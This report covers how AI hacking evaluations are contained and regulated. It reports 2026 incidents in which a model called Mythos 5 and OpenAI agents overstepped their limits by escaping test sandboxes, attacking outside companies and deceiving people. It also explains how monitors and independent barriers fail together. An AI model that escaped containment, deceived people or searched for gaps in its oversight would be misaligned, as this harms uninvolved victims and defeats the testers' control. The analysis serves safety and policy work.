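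A stop switch works only if someone notices that the other barriers have failed. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of its alert. That is quick for an organisation, but Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour too, and 15 systems ran it. The switch must not depend on the program it is meant to stop, and staff should test it before they need it.

Anthropic has built a classifier that reads each proposed action in its higher-risk tests. If the model being tested seems to be probing its sandbox aggressively or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

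Such a classifier has to be very accurate. Mythos 5's PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions and ended the run each time, practically no run of that length would finish. For nine in ten to finish, it could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 18,000. In a hacking test, a monitor also needs to be given the test's scope, so that it can check for targets outside it instead of hostile behaviour.

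### Barriers that fail together

Suppose that a test has three barriers and that each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Now suppose there is also a shared fault, one that defeats all three barriers at once, and that it occurs once in 1,000 runs. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The total becomes:

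0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

The shared fault accounts for 99.9 per cent of the danger, which changes what is worth fixing.

| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails in a run |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, no shared fault | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same barriers with a shared fault | About 1 in 999 |
| A fourth independent barrier, same shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers, shared fault ten times rarer | About 1 in 9,900 |

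In the Irregular tests, the shared fault was Anthropic's mistaken belief that the machines had no internet access. Anthropic therefore told the model that they had none, and had less reason to limit where the model could look or to watch for outside traffic. This one mistake removed or weakened several barriers that would have seemed separate. Mythos 5's reasoning was another shared fault, because it misled both the model and the monitor that Anthropic ran afterwards.

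A barrier's failure rate also may not stay fixed if an agent can search for a way past it. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a one in 1,000 chance of leading the agent to a gap in the barrier. Over 1,881 actions, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding the gap. A barrier that is adequate against a single mistake may therefore be inadequate against a program that keeps trying other routes when the intended one is blocked.

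Large numbers of runs have a similar effect. If p is the chance of a break-in per run, and equals the six in 141,006 that Anthropic first found, the number of runs needed for an even chance of at least one is:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 16,300

A 95 per cent chance takes about 70,400 runs. These numbers depend on the runs being independent. Counting Anthropic's three separate incidents instead of its six runs doubles the first figure to about 32,600, which a busy developer would still reach.

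If a barrier gets through n test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing by testing alone that it fails less than once in a million runs would therefore take about three million runs without a failure. US nuclear weapons have had to meet a similar standard since 1968: an accident must have no more than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Designers can't stage a million accidents, so they have to argue from physics and from the parts failing independently of each other. AI testers need a comparable argument, which a single fault shared by several barriers can invalidate.

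### From simulation to full operation

Staged release connects a new program to the live system a little at a time. The table shows how it might work for a new trading program.

| Stage | What the program can do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trade with invented money at invented prices | It copes with crashes, missing data and deliberate faults, and stops when told to |
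| Shadow mode | Read live prices and write its orders to a log | Staff can explain every important difference between its orders and the existing program's, including on some unusual days |
| Small live limits | Send real orders below a cap that separate software enforces | Losses stay within the predicted range, and the cap and stop switch work when staff trip them on purpose |
| Full operation | Trade normally, with a higher cap | Staff keep monitoring, and go back a stage after any major change |

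The limit on each live order should depend on how much evidence there is that the program works. If it has logged 3,000 orders in shadow mode without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. For a firm that sends 1,000 orders a day, that would mean an average of one faulty order a day. If a faulty order can lose its entire value, a limit of $100 an order keeps the average loss to at most $100 a day, while a limit of $100,000 allows up to $100,000 a day. Ten times as many orders without a mistake would justify a limit ten times as high.

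This reasoning fails if errors come in bursts, as they did at Knight, so the firm also needs a cap on total losses. It also depends on live orders behaving like the logged ones.

Knight installed its new code in stages, but the stages only scheduled the copying of files. Knight did not run a small batch of live orders through the new code before 1 August, so the staging gave it no evidence about how all eight servers would behave. Sending a few orders to each server first would probably have exposed the problem on the eighth at little cost.

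### What Anthropic, AISI and Irregular changed

Anthropic admits that before July 2026 it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run them without internet access by default and to verify this before each evaluation. It also asks them to state the scope of the test in every prompt and to monitor the runs as they happen.

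Testers should also let the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, and ideally the exercise happens inside a second sandbox. Testers should separately confirm that the task has a solution, so that the model has less reason to look for one outside the sandbox.

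Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside, though models had used various misconfigurations. That spring, the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

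Anthropic then tested its monitors on the records of the incidents and reports that the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company built the new monitors knowing what had gone wrong, and the next incident may look different.

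AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The institute also promised to add monitoring that can block an action during a run, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had finished the first phase by 1 October and could resume most testing.

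Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to write down each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding over internet access more directly than another technical check would.

Lack of time may be a harder problem. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Anthropic now wants testers to probe the sandbox at length before they start, which will be difficult unless developers also allow more time. None of the three organisations appears to have published how often its new barriers fail.

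### The Model Hardware Standard

Most of these barriers keep agents away from live systems, but Anthropic has also proposed a way to let them operate real equipment within limits. Its Model Hardware Standard, initially developed with the Janelia research campus in Virginia, is a common format for connecting AI agents to devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and lasers. Anthropic has given an early version to a group of laboratories and manufacturers, and plans to publish the standard openly after learning from their tests.

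Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the device and the computer. The driver accepts simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or to write one. The device's owner adds facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver produces a reference file listing what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a limit on a robotic arm's speed and angles.

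The limits need to be enforced at the device, because an agent does not reason about every movement. In one trial, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera and repeated this until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command. A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning would detect nothing while such a script ran, but a limit in the device's driver would still apply.

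A driver can enforce only the limits it has been given. Whether owners enter the information themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment, someone may leave out a hazard or get a number wrong. If the same agent records a limit and later relies on it, one misunderstanding makes both steps fail. Limits on individual devices also do not prevent every collision, since two robot arms can each move at a permitted speed into the same space.

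Anthropic says that Claude still needs expert oversight in physical work. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to it that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused errors in a protein experiment. An agent that makes this mistake could keep rewriting its code while a real machine spoils sample after sample without exceeding any limit.

Moving from simulated to real equipment is also becoming easier. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes software, compatible with the new standard, that lets an agent control robots in simulation and in the real world, and promotes taking code tested on a laptop straight to production. This saves work and lets developers test the program they will use. However, a single wrong setting may cause a test to move a real robot arm, so the driver's limits should be in place before anyone connects one.

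### Realism and isolation

The best argument for realistic tests is that a poor test can endanger far more people than a risky one, since a developer who underestimates a model may release it to millions of users with weak safeguards. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag puzzles because they were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that defends real networks. Such puzzles can make a model seem less or more capable than it is. It may seem more capable, for example, if it solves a puzzle with noisy methods that a real company would notice at once.

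The case for isolation is that, without it, tests put outsiders at risk. The companies that models attacked in 2026 had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the tests. Testers can also replace much of what the internet provides by installing tools beforehand or keeping local copies of software libraries and web pages. Copies go out of date and may give a model another reason to think that everything around it is fake. These problems make the test less accurate, but they don't endanger outsiders' databases.

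Even a short live test needs a person or system able to block an action before it takes effect. Limiting internet access to a few runs would not be enough by itself. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. If each run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one such run would pass 50 per cent by the third.

For most measurements, isolation with good local copies of live systems seems better. Live access is easier to defend when an isolated test leaves a specific question open and the answer could change a decision about release. Anthropic's new rule for outside testers is close to this. When a test needs the internet, the company will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

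## Laws and official guidance on testing and going live

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are company policy, so Anthropic can change them at any time. Official rules on moving from testing to live use have existed longer for armed forces and stockbrokers. These rules set out who must approve the move and what evidence they need, though outsiders do not always check that evidence.

### Weapons, and the simulations used to judge them

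DoD Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

A military service normally needs approval for such a weapon from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. By the second approval, the service must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and tries to defeat it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended, it must stop or get instructions from its operator. The service must test it again if engineers change the software or the weapon changes its own behaviour by learning.

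Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The officials who approve weapons or waive the review all work for the same department, which can rewrite the directive as long as it tells Congress.

DoD Instruction 5000.61, reissued in 2024, governs how the US Department of Defense checks and approves simulations. Developers verify that the program does what its designers specified, then validate it by measuring how closely it matches the real world for its intended use. An official then accredits it, certifying it as acceptable for a specific purpose. An AI war game accredited for training headquarters staff would therefore need a new accreditation before a commander used it to choose a real plan.

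For major weapons, US law also forbids full-rate production until operational tests are complete, and a test based only on simulation does not count. The F-35 fighter had to be tested in a simulator as well as in flight, because no range could reproduce dense enemy air defences. Validating the simulator took years longer than planned. Pilots finished the 64 simulated missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March, more than four years late. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly a thousand F-35s under "low-rate" approvals, so the rule delayed the formal decision far more than deliveries.

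The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

US commitments on nuclear weapons are much less detailed. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. None of these commitments specifies a test or names anyone to check compliance.

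The review's wording also covers the information that reaches the president, while the principle in the law concerns only what happens after the president decides. If a language model misread a warning and a president acted on its summary, the principle in the law would still be satisfied as long as people carried out every later step by hand, although the error would have the same effect as the false display of 1979.

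### Trading programs

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, regulates firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 7, a firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm in an environment separate from its production systems. The article's definition of production includes market data, databases, risk controls and the connection to the exchange. A firm may use a test environment run by an exchange or a supplier, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

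Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm must set limits in advance on the new algorithm's orders and positions, and must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year, its risk staff write a validation report, which the internal auditors check. The firm also tests its systems at twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. National regulators can demand the records and impose penalties.

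A separate test environment would probably not have saved Knight Capital, because the fault arose when a technician installed the new code on the live servers. The limits on a new algorithm's orders would have helped more, provided they also applied to the old code that started by mistake.

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a credit or capital limit or appears to be an error. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule does not require a separate test environment. In 2015, the US futures regulator proposed requiring algorithmic traders to have an isolated development environment, but dropped the plan in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

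Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market-access rule, and the SEC also found the 2012 certificate from Knight's chief executive defective. The $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had lost on the trades. A broker's main financial reason to test carefully is to avoid its own losses. The testers in the 2026 hacking incidents had less financial reason to be careful, because much of the damage fell on other companies.

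### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "sandbox" in a different sense. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but is still liable for damage to others.

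Article 60 allows companies to test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people outside a regulatory sandbox. The company must first send a plan to the national market surveillance authority. The company may start testing once the authority approves the plan, or after 30 days without an answer unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for the same length. The people involved must give informed consent, with some exceptions for law enforcement, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

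The Act originally required every member state to have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments negotiated this year move that deadline to August 2027. They also delay the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

None of this fits the 2026 hacking tests well. The Act exempts most testing done before a product reaches the market, but not real-world testing, which it defines as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Irregular's exercises were supposed to stay inside a simulation, and the Act does not make clear whether such an exercise becomes a real-world test if someone has left a connection open.

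### Official advice in the United States and Australia

The US government has so far relied on advice to guide AI tests. Its main document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the federal standards institute (NIST), the electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing test sandboxes.

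The ten voluntary practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that models with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. Before a test, the organisation should tell the agent what is in scope, restrict its network access and build a way to stop it quickly. It should also expect agents to find and exploit setup mistakes often, and should practise its response. Four practices cover monitoring, keeping evidence and shutting the agent down, and another covers checking containment before a restart. The last three are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

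The agencies define a "control incident" broadly, to cover significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not they harm an outsider. Because implicit limits count, the definition would include tests like Anthropic's, whose prompts did not state a scope. It also includes unauthorised payments and movements of machinery. The agencies define a near-miss as well, which would let organisations learn from failures that did no harm. But if an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

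The NSA and the other agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices (NSA, 2026). They recommend working with independent auditors but do not require it, and they have not said that they will check whether organisations follow the practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the work still to do.

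Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November 2026. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests. It advises them to have staff work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, and to make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible given how quickly Mythos 5 disregarded reminders. The guidance does not cover live systems, so leaders deciding whether to put an agent into service need a separate publication.

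### What California and New York require developers to report

California and New York have binding laws, but these apply to much rarer events. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is slightly simplified, because California's law also covers any death or bodily injury caused by a developer losing control of a model.

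In California, a developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Both states can seek fines from developers who fail to report.

The 2026 break-ins caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause might have applied. Mythos 5 deceived people in the UK incident by inventing identities and editing its earlier posts. But California's clause applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, so deceiving only strangers does not qualify.

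Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify. A high threshold spares a state office from reading thousands of trivial reports, but the state may not learn of the smaller failures that come before a disaster. The federal near-miss category would capture those failures if reporting were compulsory.

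### One accident under all the rules

Suppose a developer in California hires a contractor to test a new model's hacking skills. The contractor leaves an internet connection open by mistake. The model breaks into a bookkeeping firm in Ohio, copies its clients' tax records and deletes the originals. Nobody is hurt, and the firm spends $400,000 on recovery.

The weapons directive would not cover the agent even if it belonged to the military, because the directive excludes autonomous tools for cyberspace. The trading rules cover only orders sent to markets. The table shows who would have to report the break-in under the other rules.

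| Rule | Who would have to report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| US practices of October 2026 | Nobody, though they ask the tester to | The bookkeeping firm, the government and the public |
| California's and New York's AI laws | Nobody | No one, unless the damage or deception were much worse |
| EU AI Act, if it covers the model | The developer, if the harm counts as serious | The European Commission's AI Office |
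| Pending US rule on critical infrastructure | The victim, but only if it provides essential services | CISA, within 72 hours |
| State data-breach laws | The bookkeeping firm | Its clients |

The only clear duty to report therefore falls on the victim, which has to tell its clients that somebody stole their records. The pending federal rule would also put the duty on victims, who would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November.

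### Who pays

If a trading program had caused the loss, it would usually be clear who bears it, because the firm that sends an order normally has to honour the trade. Here, the bookkeeping firm would have to sue, most likely for negligence, and show that the developer or the contractor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The open connection is good evidence of carelessness. The firm could also cite the federal practices as a description of reasonable care, since courts often consider published guidance even when it is voluntary.

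The kind of damage may be a bigger obstacle. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they may disagree about whether deleted records count as damaged property. In Europe, a product liability directive covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the bookkeeping firm either. The contract between the developer and the contractor may settle which of them ultimately pays, but the victim is not a party to it.

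Few court decisions address such a claim. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has chosen not to sue.

A victim can sue only if it knows who caused the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one victim in four finds out. A tester that causes $400,000 of damage then expects to pay $100,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $150,000 on a safeguard that would prevent one such break-in. If the tester had to inform every victim, and every victim recovered its loss, the expected payment would rise to $400,000 and the safeguard would be worth buying. A duty to notify victims would therefore help prevent break-ins as well as compensate for them.

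### Computer-misuse law when nobody intended the break-in

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the developer or the contractor knew the agent was inside the bookkeeping firm's computers, so a conviction seems unlikely.

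Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, finds this hard to accept. He told a Senate hearing that accounts of OpenAI's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the acts were, but it assumes what prosecutors would have to prove. An employee has intentions that a court can attribute to an employer, while an agent is legally a tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court took that view in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over a shopping agent, and held that a person does the "accessing". There may be no such person when an agent goes somewhere that nobody sent it.

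In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled much of the early internet, which led to the best-known conviction for a program that got out of control. He had not meant to cause damage, but the appeals court held that the law required only intentional access, and he had designed the program to enter other people's computers. His case does not settle whether the law covers the AI developers, who intended their agents to attack only practice machines.

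After repeated incidents, a company's carelessness might count as knowledge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent broke out could say it had not known this could happen. This is a good argument that later accidents were foreseeable, which is central to a negligence claim. It is a weaker argument for criminal liability, because a company can know that some agent may one day break in somewhere without knowing that its own agent is breaking into a particular firm.

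Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted in the same article, considers it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. The hacking law punishes reckless damage, but only after intentional unauthorised access, so Raj's reading seems closer to its text. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit crimes, which would exclude an accidental break-in during a test.

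Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has a similar limit, since the offender must know that the access is unauthorised. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the hacking law to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Other lawyers suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat break-ins by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which would avoid the need to prove criminal intent.

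### Protecting victims without discouraging tests

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the US guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance recommends that testers coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report problems, but these practices are voluntary, so victims cannot enforce them. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company did not disclose this until outside researchers found out, according to *Media Monitor*. The publication adds that OpenAI was probably not legally required to disclose it.

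A tester can give a victim unusually good information, because a test normally produces a log of every command the agent ran. The log can show which passwords the agent took and which files it changed. Without it, the bookkeeping firm might spend weeks rebuilding a server the agent never touched and overlook a stolen password that still works. Handing over the relevant part of the log would do the tester little harm, apart from the embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

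That risk also raises the opposing worry that heavy rules would reduce testing. An independent tester may be too small to survive a large claim. A developer might respond to strict rules by running fewer or less realistic tests, and so underestimate its models. It might also stop looking for past accidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. If Kajunju's argument succeeded in court, each incident a company found would weaken its defense in the next case.

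No published study seems to have measured whether such rules reduce AI testing. Algorithmic trading has continued in Europe since the EU required separate test environments, which is mildly reassuring. But trading firms earn money from the algorithms they test, whereas much of the benefit of a hacking test goes to the public, so AI developers may be quicker than trading firms to cut back on testing when it becomes expensive.

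The worry applies more to large penalties than to a duty to tell victims. US aviation has long separated the two. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the report does not protect them from other claims. The EU's regulatory sandboxes similarly spare cooperative companies from fines but not from paying for damage. Under the same principle, the developer in the Ohio accident could avoid a fine by promptly reporting the break-in and giving the bookkeeping firm the log, and the firm could still claim the $400,000.
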